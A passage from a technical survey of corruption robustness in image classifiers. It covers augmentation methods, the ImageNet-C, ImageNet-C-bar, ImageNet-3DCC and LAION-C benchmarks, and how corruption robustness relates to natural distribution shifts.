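The score for AugMix also varies between laboratories. In 2026 Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix and measured an mCE of 71.7 on ImageNet-C, compared with 65 for the published network. A comparison against someone else's AugMix score can easily be off by several points, an error as large as the gains reported for many new methods.

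### DeepAugment and PRIME

DeepAugment alters training images with neural networks. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues took image-to-image networks, such as ones that compress and rebuild an image, and randomly disturbed their weights and activations. Photographs passed through these networks come out with odd colours, smeared edges or repeated patterns, and the classifier trains on both the altered and the original images. Each disturbance changes many pixels together, so the results are more varied than independent pixel noise.

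PRIME, by Modas, Rade and colleagues (2022), uses simple mathematical operations to change images at random. The changes alter colours, warp the image's geometry or filter its spatial frequencies, and PRIME mixes them much as AugMix does. The aim is to cover a wide range of changes without choosing operations by hand.

### Measuring how similar an augmentation is to a corruption

Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on such overlays improved accuracy on motion blur, even though no training image had motion blur. Overlaying copies with different colours did not help. They suspected that many published gains also came from training images that resembled the test corruptions, and built a measure of this similarity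 to check.

They began with a network trained without any special augmentation and used its last hidden layer to describe each alteration. For an alteration t, the description is the average change it causes in the activation vector:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the activation vector for image x. Two alterations are similar if they move the activations by similar amounts in similar directions, even if the programs that produce them have nothing in common.

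An augmentation method produces many different alterations, and a network may need only a few relevant ones. The *minimal sample distance* is therefore the distance from the corruption's average description to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the method. Suppose descriptions have two coordinates, the corruption is at (4, 0), and a method produces alterations at (3.5, 0), (0, 5) and (−4, 1). The minimal sample distance is 0.5, but the average of the three alterations is 4.6 away from the corruption, so comparing averages would wrongly suggest that the method is unrelated to it.

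An experiment with two corruptions supports using the minimum. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training fell close to zero, because a network can learn from rare examples.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, and for impulse noise it was 0.90. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical.) The correlation was weak for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation, between 0.27 and 0.35.

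A broad method usually includes something close to any given corruption, so breadth alone could produce part of this correlation. But single operations had specific effects. Adding solarize, which inverts bright pixels, brought a method much closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, and adding sideways shifts did the opposite.

Which of AugMix's alterations a model trained on also had a large effect. Training on about 100 of those most similar to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C was enough to beat the full method, by around one point at best, while training on the least similar ones lowered accuracy by around five points.

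In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) start training on heavily blurred images and sharpen them in stages, as a baby's eyesight sharpens. On CIFAR-10, the first 13 of 200 passes use strong blur and the next 27 use mainly weaker blur. After that, about a fifth of the images are still blurred so that the network retains what it learned from them. They report that this cut average error on CIFAR-10-C by up to 8.3%. The test's 15 corruptions include defocus blur, which looks much like the Gaussian blur used in training, but they see no conflict because Gaussian blur itself is not among the 15. Their "mCE" is a plain average error, so readers can't compare it with scores that divide by AlexNet's errors.

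### Ten dissimilar corruptions: ImageNet-C-bar

If gains depend on how similar the training augmentations are to the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C) from such corruptions, before checking how any augmentation method performed on it.

They adapted 30 filters and noise patterns from the web, each at ten strengths. They then sampled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions, keeping only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Harsher corruptions tend to lie further from those in ImageNet-C, so choosing by distance alone would have produced a harder test. For each candidate set, they measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that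 contributed most to these distances make up the benchmark. They include plasma and Perlin noise (both cloud-like patterns), a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, sparkles, and the rippling distortion of light through water.

The table shows how far error falls, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, whose error is 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. These are plain errors on freshly generated images, not mCE. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image. The last three rows use published networks with different training settings, which could account for a little of their advantage.

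| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| Adversarial noise (correlated) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the ranking changed. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were level on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar. Greater difficulty alone does not explain the smaller gains, because five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different design or far more training images, showed no consistent decline on the new set, and three of them did better.

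On these averages, AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their benefit, but nearly all of the remaining benefit comes from three of the ten corruptions. These three are fine patterns spread over the whole picture: scattered dark pixels (blue noise), concentric waves, and a pattern with a single spatial frequency.

| Training | Average gain on the three fine patterns | Average gain on the other seven |
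|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise (correlated) | 18.8 | −2.6 |
| DeepAugment | 21.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 26.6 | 2.0 |

Grouping the corruptions after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the difference between the groups, but that difference is very large. Mintun and colleagues also concede that blue noise resembles impulse noise, and that their measure may have overstated its distance from ImageNet-C. So these methods protect a network against fine patterns laid over the picture, including new ones, but do little against most of the other new corruptions.

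One recommendation is to split corruptions into training, development and test sets, as researchers do with images. By that standard, ImageNet-C is a test set of 15 examples, one for each corruption. The four development corruptions that come with it are too similar to those 15 to show whether a method generalises.

### Corruptions that follow the scene's depth

ImageNet-C ignores depth when it corrupts a photograph. Its fog lowers contrast by the same proportion across the whole image, for a dog in the foreground and a hill behind it alike. Real fog hides distant things more. If contrast halves every 20 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps 50% of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 12.5%.

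Kar, Yeo and colleagues published ImageNet-3DCC in 2022. It has 12 corruptions, several of which use the estimated distance to each part of the scene. Fog thickens with distance, focus blur depends on how far an object is from the plane in focus, and camera movement blurs near objects more than far ones. A network that handles uniform haze well may therefore still fail when the haze varies across the image.

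### Refining the first layer's filters

Recent papers often report all three benchmarks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, do so for a method that changes the network's filters instead of its training images. They call the computation that leads from the image to one feature map a *pathway*, and measure its sensitivity as

‖z − z′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted images and z and z′ are the resulting feature maps. A low value means that the corruption changes the feature map little in proportion to the change in the image. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the share of features with low sensitivity fell steadily from the early layers to the deep ones.

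To test whether sensitive pathways do harm, they switched off half of the first layer's pathways and fitted a new linear readout on clean images. For all 15 corruptions, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller when they kept the less sensitive half than when they kept the more sensitive half. This is weaker evidence than a rise in corrupted accuracy would be, because lower clean accuracy can also shrink the gap.

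The training method works as follows:

1. At five points early in training, the program compares the first layer's activations on clean images and on copies with altered contrast and added noise.
2. It stores the version of the layer that scores best. The score is the similarity of the two sets of activations plus a bonus that grows with training time, since later filters usually distinguish classes better.
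3. It keeps the half of the filters that are most stable and discards the rest.
4. It fills the gaps with altered copies of the stable filters, made by shuffling their colour channels and then flipping or transposing them. Transposing a filter for vertical edges gives one for horizontal edges.
5. It freezes the layer while the rest of the network continues to train.

This adds about a third of a second to a training pass that takes 38 minutes. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) before and after, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 on each benchmark.

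| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 | 62.3 → 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 | 53.1 → 51.8 |

ResNet-50 improved by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of network and training on full ImageNet. The method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C in all 28 and on ImageNet-3DCC in 26, but on ImageNet-C-bar in only 16.

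Within ImageNet-C, the benefit is also concentrated in a few corruptions. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the three noises and pixelation account for almost four-fifths of the improvement, while performance on snow, fog and brightness got worse. The copies used for choosing filters contain noise, but that is probably not the main reason. When the researchers chose a ResNet-18's filters with smooth, low-frequency disturbances instead, it scored 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, almost the same as with contrast and noise (34.9%) and above the ordinary network's 32.9%.

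Other checks cast doubt on whether the gains come from finding robust pathways. Selecting filters without diversifying them raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding random noise to the weights of the stable filters worked about as well as flipping them (35.5% against 35.6%). The full method's score ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random starts, so small differences between variants are weak evidence. When Yang and colleagues froze ResNet-50's early layers without selecting any filters, the network reached 42.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 42.7% for the pathway method. Most of the pathway method's benefit may therefore come from stopping the early layers from fitting clean images too closely. Testing a version that keeps randomly chosen filters would help show whether the choice of filters matters.

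The evidence for newer designs is more limited. Yang and colleagues tested three small networks with transformer components, which let distant parts of an image exchange information, and one related design, MambaOut. They used ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Average mCE fell by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, and three of the four networks got worse on one of the three benchmarks. Changes this small could be due to the random starting weights, and the gains may not carry over to the full set of classes. The researchers note that they did not test larger models or datasets.

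### Familiarity with the test and stability of the code

Augmentation helps partly by preparing the normalization layers for altered images. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and re-estimated its batch-normalization statistics on augmented images, without changing any weights. Its errors on corrupted images still depended on how similar the augmentation was to the corruption, though less strongly than after full training. Some of the benefit of training on similar images therefore comes from the same correction that test-time adaptation makes, except that training makes it in advance, for corruptions that resemble the augmentation.

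Patch Gaussian's gain is the clearest case of a gain from familiarity with the test corruptions, since seven-eighths of it disappears on ImageNet-C-bar. The large gains from noise training on the noise corruptions are another case. Networks trained this way do tolerate more noise, but their scores rise so much because the benchmark happens to contain three kinds of noise. DeepAugment and AugMix produce broader robustness, because their networks also resist fine patterns that appear in neither the augmentations nor ImageNet-C.

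Only measurements inside the network can show whether that resistance comes from representations that change less. Linear probes support this explanation for AugMix, though only in the later layers. For the pathway method, Yang and colleagues found that clean and corrupted activations were more alike at every depth they measured in ResNet-50, and that linear probes lost less accuracy on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC. These results are direct evidence of more stable representations, but the stability lowers mCE by only a few points and does not reliably extend to the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar.

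## Whether corruption robustness carries over to natural distribution shifts

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are new, but programs still make them by editing ImageNet's test photographs. Networks in use are also given images with unfamiliar rooms, viewpoints, countries and picture styles, which such programs don't produce. A shift is *synthetic* if researchers create it by altering existing test images, and *natural* if they collect new images and leave them unaltered.

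### Five sets of new images

These test sets all use ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet network on them without retraining it.

| Test set | Classes shared with ImageNet | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 10,000 new photographs, collected a decade later by the original procedure |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,000 black-and-white sketches |
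| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them |

All five datasets are still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tests on all of them except ObjectNet. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which is about predicting a classifier's mistakes, uses ObjectNet as an additional held-out test.

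Recht and colleagues introduced ImageNet-V2 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They closely followed the original collection procedure, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one.

Unlike ImageNet-C, natural-shift test sets such as ImageNet-V2 have no clean original of each picture. If a network does worse on ImageNet-V2, the new pictures may be harder, and we can judge the result only by comparing it with how other networks do on the same pictures.

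### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* is a network's accuracy on the shifted set beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the trend among ordinary networks, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. Suppose a network has 75% accuracy on the standard set, and the trend predicts 63% on the shifted set. If the network scores 66% there, its effective robustness is 3 points.

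The trend is close to a straight line only on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, such as the logit, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p. If the line has a slope of 1 on that scale and passes through the point in the example, it predicts about 76% for a network with 85% clean accuracy. Ten more points on the old set therefore correspond to 13 more on the new one. The second network loses 9 points to the shift and the first loses 12, but both have an effective robustness of zero because both lie on the line. A score that only subtracts clean error, as relative mCE does, would show an improvement for the second network.

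A network's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy on the shifted set falls. A second measure, *relative robustness*, is the change in that accuracy when a method is applied to a given network. For example, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of similar video frames where a mistake on any neighbouring frame counts as a failure. But adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy there by an average of 8.5 points.

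### A comparison of 204 networks

Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced both measures in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including corruptions, adversarial perturbations, stylized images and seven natural shifts. The networks included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a method intended to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data.

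Ordinary networks lay almost exactly on the trend for ImageNet-V2 and close to it for ObjectNet. Most of the networks designed for robustness also lay on the trend, so their extra training had not raised their accuracy on these sets above what their clean accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues then left out the ordinary networks and compared robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on each natural shift.

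| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 |
| Single frames from YTBB-Robust (YouTube videos) | 0.52 |

On ImageNet-V2, corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. On ImageNet-A there was no visible correlation. The video sets have fewer than 3,000 images each, but the stronger correlation there is plausible. Training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, perhaps because video frames are also compressed.

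Some single corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the average did. Robustness to ImageNet-C's stored brightness images had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNet-V2. But training on brightness changes gave networks no substantial effective robustness on natural sets of this kind, so the correlation doesn't reflect a cause that could be used to improve natural robustness. Similarly, a network trained on saturation changes lost only 1 point of accuracy to them, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but neighbouring video frames lowered its accuracy by 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

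### More training data

Training on more data was the only intervention that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and Noisy Student gained 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend.

More training data doesn't seem to help by itself. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on only 125 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. Smaller samples of ImageNet contain the same kinds of picture as the whole, so the result suggests that a larger dataset's variety matters more than its size. They also note that extra data might start to help only beyond the size of ImageNet, which this experiment could not detect.

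ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because of how its makers chose the pictures. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A small network with low accuracy therefore has almost no chance of showing an improvement, so the fact that lower class selectivity did not help on ImageNet-A is weak evidence about natural shifts in general.

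### Renditions, blurry photographs and shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) argued that these conclusions were too pessimistic. They collected ImageNet-R and 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. They also collected pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View, and trained separate networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from pictures taken in North America.

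The table shows ResNet-50's results. Apart from mCE, the figures are error rates.

| Training | mCE | ImageNet-R (%) | Real blurry photographs (%) | French shopfronts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| Stylized images | 69.3 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
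| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 53.2 | 51.7 | not tested |
| Ten times more labelled images | 65.8 | 62.8 | 54.8 | not tested |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points. Error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at about 8%, so clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Training on artificial alterations can therefore help with natural shifts.

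The blurry photographs test ImageNet-C more directly, since four of its corruptions imitate blur. Every method that helped on the artificial blurs also helped on the real ones, and the methods ranked similarly on both, but the gains differed in size. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the average error on artificial blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but cut the error on real blurry photographs by only 7 points. Some of the remaining errors on the real photographs may have nothing to do with blur, but counting them would require sharp copies of the same scenes.

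In tests on images of shopfronts, switching to French images roughly doubled every network's error, which rose from about 27% to 57% with ordinary training. An older camera or an earlier year made little difference. AugMix lowered the error on the French images by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. Networks that recognise clothing also lost much of their accuracy when the garment's size, its visibility or the viewpoint changed, and none of the methods reduced that loss much.

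Two networks with nearly the same mCE can also differ on natural shifts. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 65.3 with AugMix and 65.8 with the larger labelled dataset. The AugMix network was 3.9 points better on ImageNet-R, but the other network classified 11.4% of ImageNet-A pictures correctly, compared with 3.8% for the AugMix network.

### How both results can hold

The two groups' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison. They found that a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 14.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

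The kind of shift explains much of this pattern. A painting or an embroidery of a dog differs from an ordinary photograph of one in texture and fine detail, and so does a corrupted photograph. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet consist of ordinary photographs, whose textures are intact. A method that makes a network less dependent on particular surface detail can therefore help with paintings and embroideries but should help little with ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues reach much the same view, and take the ImageNet-R results as support for the idea that networks rely too heavily on texture. Mummadi and colleagues' experiments suggest a slightly different mechanism, in which exposure to many styles helps directly, but it leads to the same prediction.

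The correlations also depend on which networks are included. For ImageNet-R, the correlation of 0.35 covers adversarially trained networks and networks trained on extra data. Among networks that used other robustness methods, such as augmentation, it was 0.76. Corruption scores may therefore be useful for choosing between augmentation methods for renditions, but a poor guide for comparing networks whose training differs in other ways.

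ImageNet-V2 may also leave less room for improvement than the raw drop in accuracy suggests. Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found biases in how the new photographs were selected and estimated that correcting for them would shrink the drop to 3.6 points. But people classify the old and new photographs about equally well, so the new ones are not simply harder to recognise.

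### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how common such tight trends are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and compared their accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. They put the accuracies on the probit scale, which resembles the logit, and measured the linear fit with R², which is 1 when all models lie exactly on a line.

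| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog from CIFAR-10-C | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness from CIFAR-10-C | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |

For most of these shifts, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not above it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved a model above the line. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, for example, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained from scratch.

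The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data did not hold at all for tissue slides from different hospitals. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but didn't remove it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data.

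### Why noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes are clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1 is right with probability Φ(w·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ, so accuracy becomes

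Φ( (α·w·μ + β·w·Δ) / (γσ) )

In a space with many dimensions, w·Δ is close to zero, for the same reason that a random displacement rarely overcomes a margin in a wide layer. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

All linear classifiers therefore fall on one line, whatever features they use. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 82% and one with 97.7% drops to 92%. Pretraining can move a classifier off this line if the extra data contain information about Δ, because w then depends on the shift.

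The result also requires the clouds to be equally wide in all directions, but photographs vary far more in coarse detail than in fine detail. A classifier that uses a coarse feature with class averages of ±10 and a standard deviation of 5 is as accurate on clean data as one that uses a fine feature with class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Test data | Coarse feature: accuracy (%) | Fine feature: accuracy (%) |
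|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2 on both features | 96.8 | 68.6 |
| Noise twice as large as each feature's own standard deviation | 81.4 | 81.4 |

The two classifiers' accuracies diverge under uniform noise but stay close when the noise is proportional to each feature's natural variation. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 with uniform noise to 0.93 with the matched noise.

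This makes noise a useful test of which features a network depends on, which clean accuracy doesn't reveal. It also gives a reason for the weak link with ImageNet-V2. New photographs collected by the same procedure contain coarse and fine detail in roughly the usual proportions, so a network gains little accuracy on them by giving up fine detail. But the theory covers only linear classifiers and doesn't explain why Miller and colleagues found a tighter linear fit for every corruption on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

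### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons report both stronger and weaker links. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.80 between corruption robustness and out-of-distribution robustness across a range of image classifiers. Clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.62 with the first and 0.35 with the second. Allowing for it with the usual formula for partial correlation,

(0.80 − 0.62 × 0.35) / √[(1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.35²)]

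still leaves 0.79, so differences in accuracy do not produce the link. Doing the same for the number of weights leaves 0.75. Broader training data could still lie behind both kinds of robustness. The figure is close to the 0.76 that Taori and colleagues found for augmentation and similar methods on ImageNet-R, and far from their 0.24 for ImageNet-V2, so a pooled score like this one may hide large differences between shifts.

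*CNS-Bench* (2025) increases each shift gradually and shows that failures build up differently from one shift to another. Errors accumulated steadily as snow increased, but most failures under a cartoon style appeared at about the same strength, possibly because networks began to classify the images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. The gaps between networks also depended on the shift. Larger networks were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

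Pretraining helps less on real-world datasets than on datasets where researchers set the shift themselves. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 54% to 62% on the real-world datasets and from 62% to 82% on the controlled ones. Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, showed the same limitation.

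Designing a vision-language model for robustness does not guarantee that it will handle natural shifts well either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP built for robustness scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, did better than both in nearly all tests.

Some of the benefit of adapting CLIP during use carries over to natural shifts. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) presents a method, also tested on corruptions, that beat the strongest earlier one by 0.8 points on ImageNet-A, 0.7 on ImageNet-V2, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. It beat another method, BATCLIP, by 10.2 points on sketches and 2.8 on ImageNet-V2. In both comparisons, the gain was largest where the picture's style changed most and smallest on ordinary new photographs, much as it was for augmentation in 2020.

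### ImageNet-C as a measure of general robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their evidence supports this for blur and, with augmentation methods, for changes in artistic style. Their own results on shopfronts and clothing, and the near-zero correlations for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, are evidence against a broader claim.

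A network could be perfectly robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C and still fail on natural distribution shifts. If the 15 corruptions did not change its activation vectors at all, it would make the same mistakes on corrupted photographs as on clean ones. But it could still fail to recognise a chair lying on its side or a French pharmacy, because ImageNet-C contains only altered versions of photographs already in ImageNet.

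## Corruption tests for models trained on web-scale data

The noise, blur and fog in ImageNet-C are new to a network trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs. A *web-scale* model is trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, gathered from the internet with little filtering, and many of them are already noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C may therefore come partly from training on similar images, an effect similar to breaking the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions.

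### Test corruptions in the training data

Suppose two models each recognise 70% of dogs in fog, but only the second was trained on foggy pictures, thousands of them. The first must have learned features of dogs that remain detectable in fog, while the second may have learned only what dogs look like in fog. The models are equally useful in fog, but only the first model's score is a reason to expect it to also work with smoke or a scratched lens.

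In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C results for web-scale models are of the second kind. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures that resembled all four families (noise, blur, weather and digital). The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are, how strong their corruptions are, or how many show the objects in the test.

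Researchers can measure the effect of training on images similar to the test set by removing those images and retraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), pruning LAION until its images were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so similar training images cannot fully explain it. In a 2024 follow-up, *In search of forgotten domain generalization*, they separated natural photographs from renditions such as paintings and sketches, and found that much of CLIP's accuracy on a style came from training on pictures in that style.

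Both studies concern image style. An equivalent experiment on corruptions would have to remove noisy, blurred and compressed images from the training set, and these could make up a large share of a web-scale dataset.

### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues instead designed distortions that would rarely appear in images people post online. The table gives the mildest and strongest of the five levels.

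| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slightly bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
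| Geometric shapes | Scatters squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small square pieces of other photographs | 100 stickers | 1,200 stickers |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | ±50 brightness levels | ±150 to 255 levels |

LAION-C applies its distortions to 4,368 ImageNet test photographs, producing 131,040 images. It uses only 16 categories, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people cannot easily choose among 1,000. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from more than one category. To score an ordinary ImageNet network, they average its probabilities over all the ImageNet classes in each category, so that categories with many classes, such as dogs, have no advantage.

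They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2024 that answer questions about images.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

The word search is one of three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to LAION than LAION-C is. Another is that the models were less accurate on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. Their accuracy levelled off on that version but varied widely on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that if the same models do much worse on one test than on another, the harder test is probably further from their training data.

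This is weak evidence because LAION-C was designed to be hard. Its distortions were chosen because they challenged models in preliminary tests, and the strongest level was set so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than chance. A familiar corruption would also be very hard at that strength. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem with ImageNet-C-bar by choosing new corruptions that were, on average, about as hard as the old ones.

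The remaining evidence is a distance between image collections. Li and colleagues passed images through a CLIP network and summarised each collection by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its feature vectors. The Fréchet distance between two collections is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to the squared Wasserstein distance that Schneider and colleagues used to compare activations on clean and corrupted images. The result was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

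The distance depends on more than how unusual a distortion is. Strong noise moves CLIP's features far even if some training images are noisy. The choice of objects also matters, since LAION-C covers only 16 categories. Measuring the distance from LAION to clean ImageNet photographs would show how much of the distances of 40 and 70 comes from the photographs themselves.

The best argument for LAION-C is therefore its design, because few web pages contain photographs redrawn as bent vertical lines. The case is weaker for mosaics and glitches, which are probably rare in LAION but not absent. People post photo mosaics and "glitch art" online, and Li and colleagues based their glitch program on a public tool for making such pictures.

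### Training on the distortions

A very hard test might be impossible to pass because the distortions have destroyed the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues used ViT-H, a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and then on labelled ImageNet images. They trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet photographs altered by the six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
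|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
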